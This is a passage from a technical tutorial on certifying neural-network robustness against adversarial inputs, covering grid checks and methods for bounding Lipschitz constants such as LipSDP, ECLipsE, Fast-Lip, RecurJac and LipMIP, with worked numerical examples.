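This holds because any input closer to x than D − r has its nearest grid point closer to x than D, so that grid point passes and the input has class c. The tester therefore finds the largest ball around x whose test points all pass and subtracts r from its radius. The distance from x to the nearest misclassified grid point is an upper bound on the radius within which every input has class c.

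For the two-input network in L∞ distance, with τ = 0.04 and K = 4, the covering radius is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.08. Every grid point within 0.20 of the centre has a margin of at least 0.1 and passes. At u = −0.24, v = 0.24, the margin is 0.02, below the threshold, so D = 0.24 and the safe radius is at least 0.22. The nearest misclassified grid points are 0.28 away, so the safe radius lies between 0.22 and 0.28. Its true value is 0.25.

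Applying the published error bound to the same grid would subtract 0.02 from 0.28 and give a lower bound of 0.26, which is above the true radius. The theorem does not apply here because the grid point with margin 0.02 violates its step condition.

### What a failed check means

A check can fail in different ways, and only one of them shows that the region is unsafe:

| Result at a test point | What it establishes |
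|---|---|
| another class wins, point inside the region | the region is unsafe, and the point is an adversarial example |
| another class wins, point outside the region | an upper bound on the maximum safe radius; the region itself remains undecided |
| class c wins, margin K·r or less | nothing yet about the inputs around that point |

Where class c wins by too small a margin, the tester can refine the grid locally, look for a smaller K that is valid there, or search nearby for an adversarial example.

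In the nine-test check of the two-input example, eight squares pass and the one centred at u = −0.133, v = 0.133 fails. Splitting this square into four smaller squares halves the threshold to 0.133. The smallest of the four new margins is 0.167, so all four pass. The region is therefore verified as safe after 13 tests in total, compared with 25 on the uniform grid.

A smaller Lipschitz constant for the undecided square removes the need for new tests. Throughout that square, u is negative and v is positive, so the margin is 0.5 + u − v and its L∞ constant is 2. With K = 2, the threshold for the square is 0.133. The existing margin of 0.233 exceeds this, so the original nine tests are a complete proof.

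Neither remedy can succeed if the region is unsafe. Suppose the tester enlarges d to 0.3 and again divides the region into nine squares. The network's answer is A at all nine centres, but the margin at u = −0.2, v = 0.2 is only 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.4 with K = 4 and the threshold of 0.2 with the local constant of 2. The margin falls as u decreases and v increases, so the tester checks the corner u = −0.3, v = 0.3. There A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6, so the corner is an adversarial example and the region is unsafe.

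## Bounding the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space

For the two-input network, the margin constant K came from reading the slopes off a formula, which is infeasible for a network with thousands of units. Computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so practical methods compute a larger one that is provably valid. A global constant is usually larger than a local one, but a tester can compute it once and reuse it for every image.

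### The product of layer norms

Most networks alternate between linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add a bias, and activation functions such as ReLU. Suppose one layer has Lipschitz constant 2 and the next has constant 3. A change of size s in the input becomes at most 2s after the first layer and 6s after both, so the two together have a constant of at most 6. Likewise, the product of all the layers' constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

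The bias has no effect on a linear layer's constant, because it cancels in the difference between two outputs. The constant is therefore the norm of the weight matrix W, meaning the largest factor by which W can enlarge a change:

- In L∞, every input may change by 1 at once. Each output then changes by up to the sum of the absolute weights in its row, so the matrix norm is the largest row sum.
- In L1, the worst change spends its whole budget on one input, which reaches the outputs through one column. The matrix norm is the largest column sum of absolute weights.
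- In L2, the matrix norm is the largest singular value, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW.

A grid check needs a Lipschitz constant for the margin. If the last layer is linear, subtracting a rival class's row of weights from class c's row gives a single row that computes the difference between the two scores. The tester computes the product bound with this row in place of the last layer, repeats this for each rival, and keeps the largest result.

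The two-input network has one rival and three hidden units, ReLU(u), ReLU(−u) and ReLU(v). Its first weight matrix has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The margin is 0.5 + 3·ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(v), so the last layer is the row (3, −1, −1).

| Norm | First layer | Last layer | Product | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 3.32 | 4.69 | 3.16 |
| L1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

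### Convolutions, residual connections and activations

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across the image. The layer is still linear, and its matrix repeats the kernel's weights. In L∞, the matrix's norm is at most the sum of the absolute kernel weights that feed one output channel, maximised over channels. In L2, its norm is the largest singular value of the whole matrix, and the norm of the kernel alone can be too small to serve as a bound. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) has an L2 norm of about 1.73, but applying it to a long constant signal triples every value except those at the ends.

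A residual block computes x + φ(x), adding its input to the output of some function φ. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the constant of φ. This bound can be loose. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block's constant is 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, extend the rule to any network without loops. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add the results over all paths. If all paths meet at certain points, the tester can bound each stretch between those points separately and multiply the bounds. With the same constants for the parts, this product equals the sum over paths, although Luo and colleagues describe it as significantly tighter. The product does take less computation, since ten residual blocks in a row already have 1,024 paths.

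Activation functions also contribute a factor each. Luo and colleagues give these values and correct two of them:

| Activation | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 |
| leaky ReLU, ELU | the larger of 1 and the parameter α |
| sigmoid | ¼ (earlier literature: 1) |
| softmax | ½ (earlier literature: 1) |
| Swish | about 1.1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |

The sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has slope s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of ¼ at s = ½. For softmax, the slope of probability pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own score and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to any other score j. The absolute values of these slopes add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which never exceeds ½. Since the matrix of slopes is symmetric, ½ is a valid Lipschitz constant for softmax in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

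The old value of 1 is safe for sigmoid, but it makes the product 256 times larger than necessary in a network with four sigmoid layers. Using 1 for GELU makes the product too small, by a factor of about 4.3 over twelve layers.

### Power iteration

Row and column sums are easy to compute, but the largest singular value of a big matrix is not. The standard tool is power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector a of length 1, with one entry per output of the layer.
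2. Compute Wᵀa and scale it to length 1. Call the result b.
3. Compute Wb. Its length is the current estimate of the norm. Scale Wb to length 1 and use it as the new a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

Each round strengthens the direction that W stretches most, relative to all others. According to Luo and colleagues, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values of W. For a convolution, the tester can apply the layer and its transpose without writing out the matrix.

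For the first layer of the two-input network, power iteration starting from a = (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 1.166, 1.301, 1.378, 1.405 and 1.412 as its first five estimates of the norm. The true norm is 1.414, so all five are too low. An estimate can't exceed the norm, because it is the length of Wb and b has length 1. Since the estimates can be too low, their product across layers is not a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

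Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) name it as an efficient alternative in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. Let G = WᵀW, whose largest eigenvalue is σ₁². A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never less than its largest eigenvalue. The Frobenius norms of G, G² and G⁴ therefore bound σ₁², σ₁⁴ and σ₁⁸. In the example, taking the square, fourth and eighth roots gives upper bounds on σ₁ of 1.495, 1.425 and 1.415.

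### Why the product is too large

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite experiments in which the product was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. They also prove that for a single layer followed by its activation, the product is exact for almost all square weight matrices, so the looseness comes from stacking layers.

The two-input network shows two causes. One is that the layers' worst directions do not line up. In L2, the first layer stretches changes in u the most and turns them into hidden changes proportional to (1, −1, 0), but the last layer responds most to hidden changes proportional to (3, −1, −1). If all three hidden units were active at once, the margin would have slopes 4 and −1, with an L2 length of √17 ≈ 4.12. This misalignment accounts for the drop from 4.69 to 4.12.

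The other cause is that ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) are never active together. The slope in u is 3 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, but never 4. This lowers the L2 constant from 4.12 to 3.16. In L∞, the absolute values of the slopes 4 and −1 add up to 5, which equals the product, so the whole gap between 5 and 4 comes from these two units.

In deeper networks, a unit may never be active. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x even though the product of the weight norms is a million.

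The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layer norms but not the network's output. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large products. Rescaling can also lower the product. In the example, rewriting ReLU(u) as 1.155·ReLU(u/1.155) and ReLU(−u) as 2·ReLU(−u/2) lowers the first layer's L2 norm to 1 and raises the last layer's to 4.12, so the product falls from 4.69 to 4.12.

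Kuang and colleagues used a standard optimiser to search for such a rescaling in a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on MNIST. The product fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. If the layer norms are themselves upper bounds, every rescaling gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

### SeqLip

SeqLip, which Virmaux and Scaman published in 2018, corrects for misalignment. At any smooth point, each ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so the gradient of a network with one hidden layer is W₁DW₀, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Maximising the L2 norm of W₁DW₀ over all patterns D gives a guaranteed bound. The example has eight patterns, and the largest norm is 4.12, with all units active. The bound stays above 3.16 because the maximisation includes patterns that no input produces. A hidden layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. A search that tries only some of them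 may miss the worst one and give a result that is too low.

For deeper networks, SeqLip treats each pair of neighbouring layers separately. As Luo and colleagues report, Virmaux and Scaman also derived a bound that avoids the search. It multiplies the product of norms by one correction factor for each pair:

√((1 − r − r′)·m² + r + r′ + r·r′)

Here r and r′ are the ratios of the second-largest to the largest singular value in the two layers. The number m measures the alignment between two unit vectors, the hidden change that the earlier layer produces most strongly and the one to which the next layer responds most strongly. It is the larger, in absolute value, of the sum of the positive entries and the sum of the negative entries in their entry-by-entry product. In the example, r = 0.707, r′ = 0 and m = 0.853, which gives a factor of 0.959 and a bound of 4.50.

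Another version divides the product by π for each pair of layers. The factor approaches 1/π if the hidden layers are very wide, the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers are random and independent, and the ratios r are negligible. Luo and colleagues point out that the vectors are not independent in real networks. In the example, dividing by π gives 1.49, less than half the true constant, so this version cannot be used in a certificate.

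### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, analyzes all the layers together and uses the fact that most activation functions never decrease. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with σ(3x) − σ(2x), where σ is an activation function. If the tester knows only that the slope of σ lies between −1 and 1, the slope of this difference could be as large as 5. If the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, subtracting the second term can't increase the slope, so it is at most 3.

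The derivation for one hidden layer goes as follows:

1. Compare two inputs that differ by δ. The inputs of the hidden units differ by a = W₀δ. Let b be the resulting change in their outputs, so the network's output changes by W₁b.
2. For each unit i, the change bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, because the slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to aᵢbᵢ − bᵢ² ≥ 0. (For an activation with slopes between α and β, the condition is (bᵢ − αaᵢ)(bᵢ − βaᵢ) ≤ 0.)
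3. Multiply each of these inequalities by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is a non-negative number still to be chosen, and add them up. The sum is also non-negative.
4. L is a valid constant if ‖W₁b‖² − L²‖δ‖² ≤ 0 for every possible pair of changes. It is enough to find λᵢ such that, for all δ and b whatsoever,

‖W₁b‖² − L²‖δ‖² + 2·Σ λᵢ(aᵢbᵢ − bᵢ²) ≤ 0.

For changes that a network can produce, the sum is non-negative, so the rest of the expression has to be zero or negative.

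The left-hand side is quadratic in δ and b. Let T be the diagonal matrix with the numbers λᵢ on its diagonal. The inequality holds for all δ and b exactly when the following matrix has no positive eigenvalue:

| | δ | b |
|---|---|---|
| δ | −L²·I | W₀ᵀT |
| b | TW₀ | W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T |

Finding the smallest L² for which suitable λᵢ exist is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that constrains a matrix's eigenvalues. Deeper networks give a larger matrix of the same kind, in which each layer shares entries only with adjacent layers.

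For the two-input network, the best choice is λ = (12.75, 4.25, 17), which gives L² = 17. The bound is therefore L ≈ 4.12, the same as the rescaled product. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that the matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary, so LipSDP generally gives an upper bound rather than the exact constant, even with one hidden layer.

No method that uses only the weights could give a tighter bound here. Suppose the hidden units were ReLU(u + 1), ReLU(1 − u) and ReLU(v), with the same weights but different biases. The first two are both active between u = −1 and u = 1, so the margin actually has slopes 4 and −1 there when v is positive. Since LipSDP does not use the biases, its bound must also hold for this network. Kuang and colleagues show that the resulting overestimate can grow with the width of each layer, and that it has no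 limit for sine activations. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero everywhere, but a different bias would give it a slope of up to 2.

A variant with a single λ for each layer takes less computation but gives a bound of 4.38 in the example. Kuang and colleagues point out that, unlike the full method, it also cannot undo a bad scaling of the weights.

### The error in the full-matrix version

The original LipSDP theorem also allowed T to have off-diagonal entries, which link pairs of units and appeared to give tighter bounds, but that version is false. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses a diagonal T for this reason and credits Pauli and colleagues with the counterexamples.

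The extra terms rest on the claim that, for any two units,

(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂) − (b₁ − b₂)² ≥ 0.

If the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and that of another rises from −1 to 0, both inputs change by 1, so a₁ − a₂ = 0. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0, so b₁ − b₂ = 1 and the left-hand side is −1.

A small network shows the damage. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, so its constant is 1. Both hidden inputs always change by the same amount, which reduces the extra term to −(b₁ − b₂)². The output changes by b₁ − b₂. Giving the pair a λ of ½ therefore makes the condition

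(b₁ − b₂)² − L²δ² − (b₁ − b₂)² ≤ 0,

which holds with L = 0. The full-matrix version would "prove" that the function is constant. A tester who uses LipSDP software should confirm that T is diagonal.

### Splitting the problem by layer

The diagonal version is sound but takes a lot of computation. Its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. For a training procedure that solves the same kind of program, ul Abdeen and colleagues say that computation grows with the cube of the number of units. At that rate, doubling the width of every layer would multiply the work by about eight.

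Splitting the problem into independent conditions for each layer gives no better bound than the product of the layers' L2 norms. ul Abdeen and colleagues show that the best solution of each condition is the square of that layer's L2 norm, so combining them gives the same product. A useful split has to pass information from one layer to the next.

Xu and Sivaranjani found such a split in *ECLipsE* (2024). Their method carries forward a matrix P with the property that, for every change h in the current layer's output, the input change that caused it satisfies

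‖δ‖² ≥ hᵀPh.

At the input, h is δ itself and P is the identity matrix. If the next layer has weights W and the tester picks a diagonal matrix Λ of non-negative multipliers for its units, the same reasoning as in LipSDP gives the new matrix

P′ = 2Λ − ΛWP⁻¹WᵀΛ.

The squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of VP⁻¹Vᵀ, where V contains the output layer's weights and P is the matrix obtained after the last hidden layer. Each step uses only one layer's weights and the matrix from the previous step. Any Λ that keeps P′ positive definite gives a valid bound, but some choices give smaller bounds than others.

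ECLipsE finds Λ by solving a small semidefinite program for each layer, which makes P′ as large as possible in the directions to which the next layer responds. With one hidden layer this is the same problem as LipSDP, so it also gives 4.12 in the example. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no optimisation problem and sets Λ to the identity matrix divided by the L2 norm of WP⁻¹Wᵀ. In the example Λ is half the identity, and the bound is √19.33 = 4.40. The ECLipsE-Fast bound is never worse than the plain product, because each step divides the smallest eigenvalue of P by at most the square of the layer's norm.

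Wang and colleagues review how these methods scale. ECLipsE's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers, but its memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast takes almost the same time for deep and shallow networks but usually gives looser bounds. The later variants ECLipsE-SN, ECLipsE-GC, ECLipsE-GCS and ECLipsE-Shift use other formulas for Λ and often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast with similar computation. EP-LipSDP instead rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum and solves it with gradient-type methods that need much less memory.

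On the MNIST network of width 100, Kuang and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.88 from ECLipsE in 4 minutes 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling the product had already lowered the bound from 26.78 to just over halfway towards 17.88, in about a tenth of the time. They report that the remaining gap almost disappears for some networks, such as those trained with an adaptive optimiser. It therefore seems sensible to try rescaling before any slower method.

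ECLipsE applies to fully connected networks, so a convolutional layer has to be written out as a full matrix. The matrix between two neighbouring layers with 16 channels of 28 by 28 values (12,544 units each) has 157 million entries, most of them zero. *ECLipsE* leaves residual networks and a better treatment of convolutions to future work. A successor, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), accepts separate slope limits for each unit, which allows tighter bounds near a given input.

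### Polynomial optimisation

LipSDP and its successors bound the L2 constant, but many robustness questions concern L∞. Converting an L2 constant to L∞ multiplies it by √n, which may cancel the gain in tightness. In the two-input example, the result is √2 × 4.12 = 5.83, worse than the L∞ product of 5.

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, bound the L∞ constant directly and use the biases. They describe the slope s of a ReLU with input z by two polynomial conditions: s(s − 1) = 0, which forces s to be 0 or 1, and (s − ½)z ≥ 0, which makes s 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive. The gradient is a polynomial in these slopes, so finding its largest dual norm is a polynomial optimisation problem, and a series of semidefinite programs can bound the solution from above. LipOpt, an earlier method based on linear programming,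 allowed each slope to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the unit's input.

At z = 0 the conditions permit both slopes, 0 and 1. In the two-input network, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) share a crease at u = 0, so both can have slope 1 there, and the polynomial problem gives 5 instead of 4. Moving the creases slightly apart, so that the two units never have slope 1 at the same point, would lower the answer to 4. The result is a valid Lipschitz constant in both cases.

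For one fully connected random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, Chen and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 2.68. LipOpt gave 4.68 and needed about seven times as much solver time, while a more precise version of LipOpt ran out of memory. Random sampling found a slope of 1.86, so the true constant lies between 1.86 and 2.68. For a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 units, their bound was 2.05 and the largest sampled slope was only 0.62.

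These methods do not scale to much larger networks. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Magron and Wang, 2022) shows that the size of the matrices at step r of the standard series is proportional to the number of ways to choose r items from n + r, where n is the number of variables. For 784 variables and r = 2, that is 308,505 rows. Chen and colleagues reduce the size by using the fact that most of their constraints each involve only a few variables.

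### Attention layers

Transformers contain attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer receives a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. It computes the weights by applying softmax to the dot products between tokens. The tokens determine both the weights and the values being averaged, and the weights shift more abruptly as the tokens get larger.

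Dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. This can be seen with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, z and −z, when every weight matrix equals 1. The first token's dot products are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the tokens, 0. If the first token rises slightly, its output shifts towards z, and the slope at this point is (1 + 2z²)/3. The slope is 1 for z = 1, 67 for z = 10 and 6,667 for z = 100, and it grows without limit as z increases. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no such constant exists in any p-norm, including L1, L2 and L∞.

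On a bounded set of inputs, attention does have a constant. For n tokens of length at most R, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a bound in L2, which Luo and colleagues give as

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

The matrix V transforms the averaged tokens, and A combines the two matrices used in the dot products. The bound grows roughly like R² with the size of the tokens and like √n with the length of the sequence, whereas an earlier bound grew like n². Some configurations of tokens have slopes that grow like R², so any valid bound must grow at least that fast with R.

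Image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the first layer's inputs are bounded. For later layers, the tester has to derive the bound R from the earlier layers. Many transformers normalise each token's vector, which limits the vector's length to about the square root of its number of entries (before any learned scaling). But normalisation divides by √(variance + ε), so its slope can reach 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common setting ε = 0.00001.

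For an image model with 197 tokens of 768 entries each, where V and A have norm 1, R is about 27.7 after normalisation and the bound for one attention layer is about 37,000. The bounds for twelve such layers would multiply to more than 10⁵⁴, which makes a grid check infeasible.

The newest result that Luo and colleagues cover, by Yudin and colleagues (2025), gives a finer bound by replacing the fixed constant ½ for softmax with the actual size of the softmax slopes. That size is close to zero wherever nearly all of a token's attention weight falls on one other token. Because the bound depends on the input, a certificate must use the bound's largest value over the whole perturbation region.

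### Comparison of the methods

Unless otherwise noted, the last column gives the L2 bound for the two-input network, whose exact Lipschitz constant is 3.16. "MNIST network" means the three-layer network of width 100.

| Method | Norm | Guaranteed? | Reported network and bound | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | L1, L2, L∞ | yes, if each layer norm is an upper bound | MNIST network: 26.78 | 4.69 |
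| Product after rescaling | L2 | yes, on the same condition | MNIST network: 21.94 in 31 seconds | 4.12 |
| SeqLip, all patterns | L2 | yes | none | 4.12 |
| SeqLip, correction factors | L2 | yes | none | 4.50 |
| SeqLip, division by π | L2 | no | none | 1.49, too low |
| LipSDP, diagonal T | L2 | yes | none | 4.12 |
| LipSDP, full matrix T | L2 | no | none | can give 0 for a function with constant 1 |
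| ECLipsE | L2 | yes | MNIST network: 17.88 in 4 min 46 s | 4.12 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | L2 | yes | none | 4.40 |
| Polynomial optimisation | L∞ | yes | 80 inputs, 80 hidden units: 2.68 | at most 1.44 times the exact constant of the reported network |
| Attention bound | L2 | yes, for tokens of bounded length | none | about 37,000 for one layer of the image model |

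## Bounding or exactly computing the constant near one input

In a ReLU network, a local Lipschitz constant is often much smaller than the global one, because most units cannot switch between active and inactive within a small region. A unit has slope 1 if its input stays positive throughout the region and slope 0 if its input stays negative. Only the remaining units can make the gradient vary within the region.

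The nine-test check of the two-input example used a smaller constant on one square. A tester can likewise use a separate constant for every box in the region, because the covering proof compares each input only with the centre of its own box.

### The two-input example with four tests

The margin of the two-input network is 0.5 + 3·ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(v), where u and v range from −0.2 to 0.2. The lines u = 0 and v = 0 divide this square into four boxes with sides of 0.2. Every point in a box is within 0.1 of its centre in L∞ distance, so r = 0.1. With the global constant K = 4, the margin at every centre has to exceed Kr = 0.4.

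| Box centre (u, v) | Margin | Slopes in u and v | K on the box | Threshold K·r | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1, −1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 3, −1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.8 | 3, 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With K = 4, the first two boxes fail, the second because its margin only equals the threshold. When each box uses its own constant, all four pass, so four tests are enough for the proof that took 25 with the global constant. The guaranteed margins are also exact, because the margin is linear on each box. The smallest, 0.1, is the true minimum over the square.

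A smaller region around the original input would not have lowered the constant. That input lies at u = 0, v = 0, where the creases cross, so every ball around it contains points with slopes 3 and −1. The boxes work because their edges follow the creases. A real network has too many creases to trace by hand, so the tester needs a method to find which units can switch state within a given box.

### Fast-Lip

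Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced such a method, Fast-Lip. It works as follows:

1. Bound the input of every unit over the region. For a first-layer unit, this input can differ from its value at x by at most d times the dual norm of the unit's weights. For later layers, replace each ReLU that might switch with two parallel lines, one below it and one above. If its input z lies between −1 and 3, for example, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). Each later unit's input then lies between two linear functions of the pixels, and a formula gives their extreme values on the region.
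2. Sort the units. A unit is always on if its lower limit is at least 0, always off if its upper limit is at most 0, and undecided otherwise.
3. Bound each entry of the gradient. With one hidden layer, a unit that is on adds the product of two weights to the slope in pixel k: the weight from the pixel to the unit and the weight from the unit to the margin. Add up these products for the units that are always on. For the upper limit of the slope, also add the positive products of the undecided units, and for the lower limit add the negative ones.
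4. In a deeper network, repeat step 3 layer by layer, with a range in place of each number.
5. For each pixel, keep whichever limit is larger in absolute value. The dual norm of the resulting list is a guaranteed bound on the Lipschitz constant.

On the full square of the two-input example, all three units are undecided. Fast-Lip then bounds the slope in u between 0 and 4 and the slope in v between −1 and 0, which gives an L∞ bound of 5. The exact value is 4. The bound is larger because Fast-Lip allows ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) to be on together, which is impossible. On each of the four boxes, no unit is undecided, so Fast-Lip gives the exact constants in the table.

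Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lip on MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, averaging over 100 images and certifying each against one randomly chosen rival class. In L∞ distance, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 0.025 for a two-layer network and 0.012 for a three-layer one. The product of layer norms gave 0.0026 and 0.00007 for the same networks. Fast-Lip took 0.2 seconds per image on the two-layer network and 1.1 seconds on the three-layer one.

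The certified radii are still well below the true ones. For networks with only 20 units per layer, an exact solver could find the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That distance averaged 0.078 with two layers, where Fast-Lip certified 0.027, and 0.068 with three layers, where Fast-Lip certified 0.014. The gap widens with depth because step 4 combines ranges that are already too wide.

### RecurJac

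Part of the excess comes from bounding each gradient entry on its own. Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes p = ReLU(x₁) and q = ReLU(x₂), and its output is

ReLU(p + 2q + 2) + ReLU(p − q).

The first of the two outer units is always on. The second is undecided, with a slope s that can be 0 or 1. The output therefore has slope 1 + s in p and 2 − s in q. Each slope can reach 2, so Fast-Lip gives an L∞ bound of 4. But they cannot both reach 2 at once, because the first requires s = 1 and the second requires s = 0. Their sum is always 3, which is the true constant.

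RecurJac, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) proposed as an improvement on Fast-Lip, gives a bound of 3 here. Whatever s is, 1 + s and 2 − s are both positive, so the sum of the slopes is largest when both first-layer units are on. After fixing those two units, RecurJac can merge the weights of the two layers before it accounts for s, which gives the undecided unit a weight of 1 − 1 = 0 and removes it from the calculation. In a deeper network, RecurJac repeats this merging from layer to layer. Where the sign of an entry is uncertain, it uses ranges instead.

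The method also covers activations such as sigmoid and tanh, whose slopes vary continuously. If the input of a sigmoid unit stays between 2 and 3, for example, its slope stays between 0.045 and 0.105, well below the global maximum of 0.25.

RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip for a network with H layers. Zhang and colleagues report that RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one local constant, against 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip, on a ten-layer network for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. RecurJac's local constants were up to about 100 times smaller than Fast-Lip's in their experiments. As they enlarged the region, RecurJac's bound rose and then levelled off at a value that holds globally and is far below the product of layer norms.

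The gain in certified radius was smaller, at least on the shallower networks where it was measured. On a four-layer MNIST network, the average L∞ radius for the class with the second-highest score rose from 0.016 to 0.021. On a network of the same size trained on adversarial examples, it rose from 0.042 to 0.074.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to combine constants for regions of different sizes. An earlier example had a margin of 0.5 and a margin constant of 3 within distance 0.1 of x, 4 within 0.2 and 10 within 0.4. The best single constant certified a radius of 0.125. Along a straight line outwards from x, the margin falls by at most 0.3 over the first 0.1 and then at a rate of at most 4, so it cannot reach zero before 0.1 + 0.2/4 = 0.15. Combining the constants therefore certifies this larger radius with no further tests.

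### Linear bounds on the gradient

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) bounds gradient entries with linear functions instead of ranges. The method extends the network, which computes the scores, with a part that works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient and its norm. The technique that bounds unit inputs with pairs of lines then applies to the added part too, given suitable lines for its two non-linear steps, the slope of an activation and the norm.

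Bounding each term by a line is useful when the sign of an entry is uncertain. Suppose a slope contains the sum s₁Y + s₂(2 − Y), where Y lies between −1 and 3, and s₁ and s₂ lie between 0 and 1. Each term can reach 3, so adding their separate maximums gives a bound of 6. But the first term is at most 0.75(Y + 1), and the second is at most 0.75(3 − Y). Adding these two lines cancels Y and gives a bound of 3, which is the true maximum.

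Like *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, the polynomial method can use local information. Chen and colleagues restrict their problem to an L∞ region by adding one quadratic constraint per pixel.

### The Clarke gradient and the chain rule

At a crease, exact methods use the Clarke generalised gradient, which is the set of averages of nearby gradients. For ReLU(z) at z = 0, this set is the interval from 0 to 1.

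Software computes gradients with the chain rule, which multiplies slopes layer by layer. At a crease, the result can lie outside the Clarke gradient. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. The software library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0.

The error occurs because two units switch at the same place. Jordan and Dimakis define a network as being in general position if its creases never coincide in this way. More exactly, each additional crease must lower by one the dimension of the set where the creases meet. They prove that in such networks the chain rule, with every permitted choice of slope at a crease, gives exactly the Clarke gradient. They also prove that the weights that put a network outside general position have measure zero, so random weights almost never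 produce such a network.

The two-input network is an exception, since ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) share a crease. Max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several values, can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues rewrite it with ReLUs as

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b),

which contains another such pair. Fortunately the error is on the safe side: Chen and colleagues prove that the largest chain-rule gradient norm is a valid Lipschitz constant on any convex region, even if it is not the smallest one.

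### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the exact L1 or L∞ constant for ReLU networks in general position on a bounded region with flat sides. It finds the steepest gradient by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

For each undecided unit, whose input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit h, the program has a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

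z ≤ h·a and z ≥ l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force z to be at least 0, and if a = 0, they force it to be at most 0. So a is the slope of the unit. The backward calculation then has to multiply a by some partial slope y from the layers above. A product of two variables is not linear, but if y lies between −M and M, linear constraints can still express e = a·y:

−M·a ≤ e ≤ M·a and y − M·(1 − a) ≤ e ≤ y + M·(1 − a).

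The first pair forces e to be 0 when a = 0, and the second pair forces e to equal y when a = 1. LipMIP computes the limits it needs with the same bound propagation as Fast-Lip. A standard solver then maximises the gradient's norm over all inputs in the region and all settings of the undecided units. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. A faster variant, LipLP, allows a to be any value between 0 and 1 and gives a looser bound.

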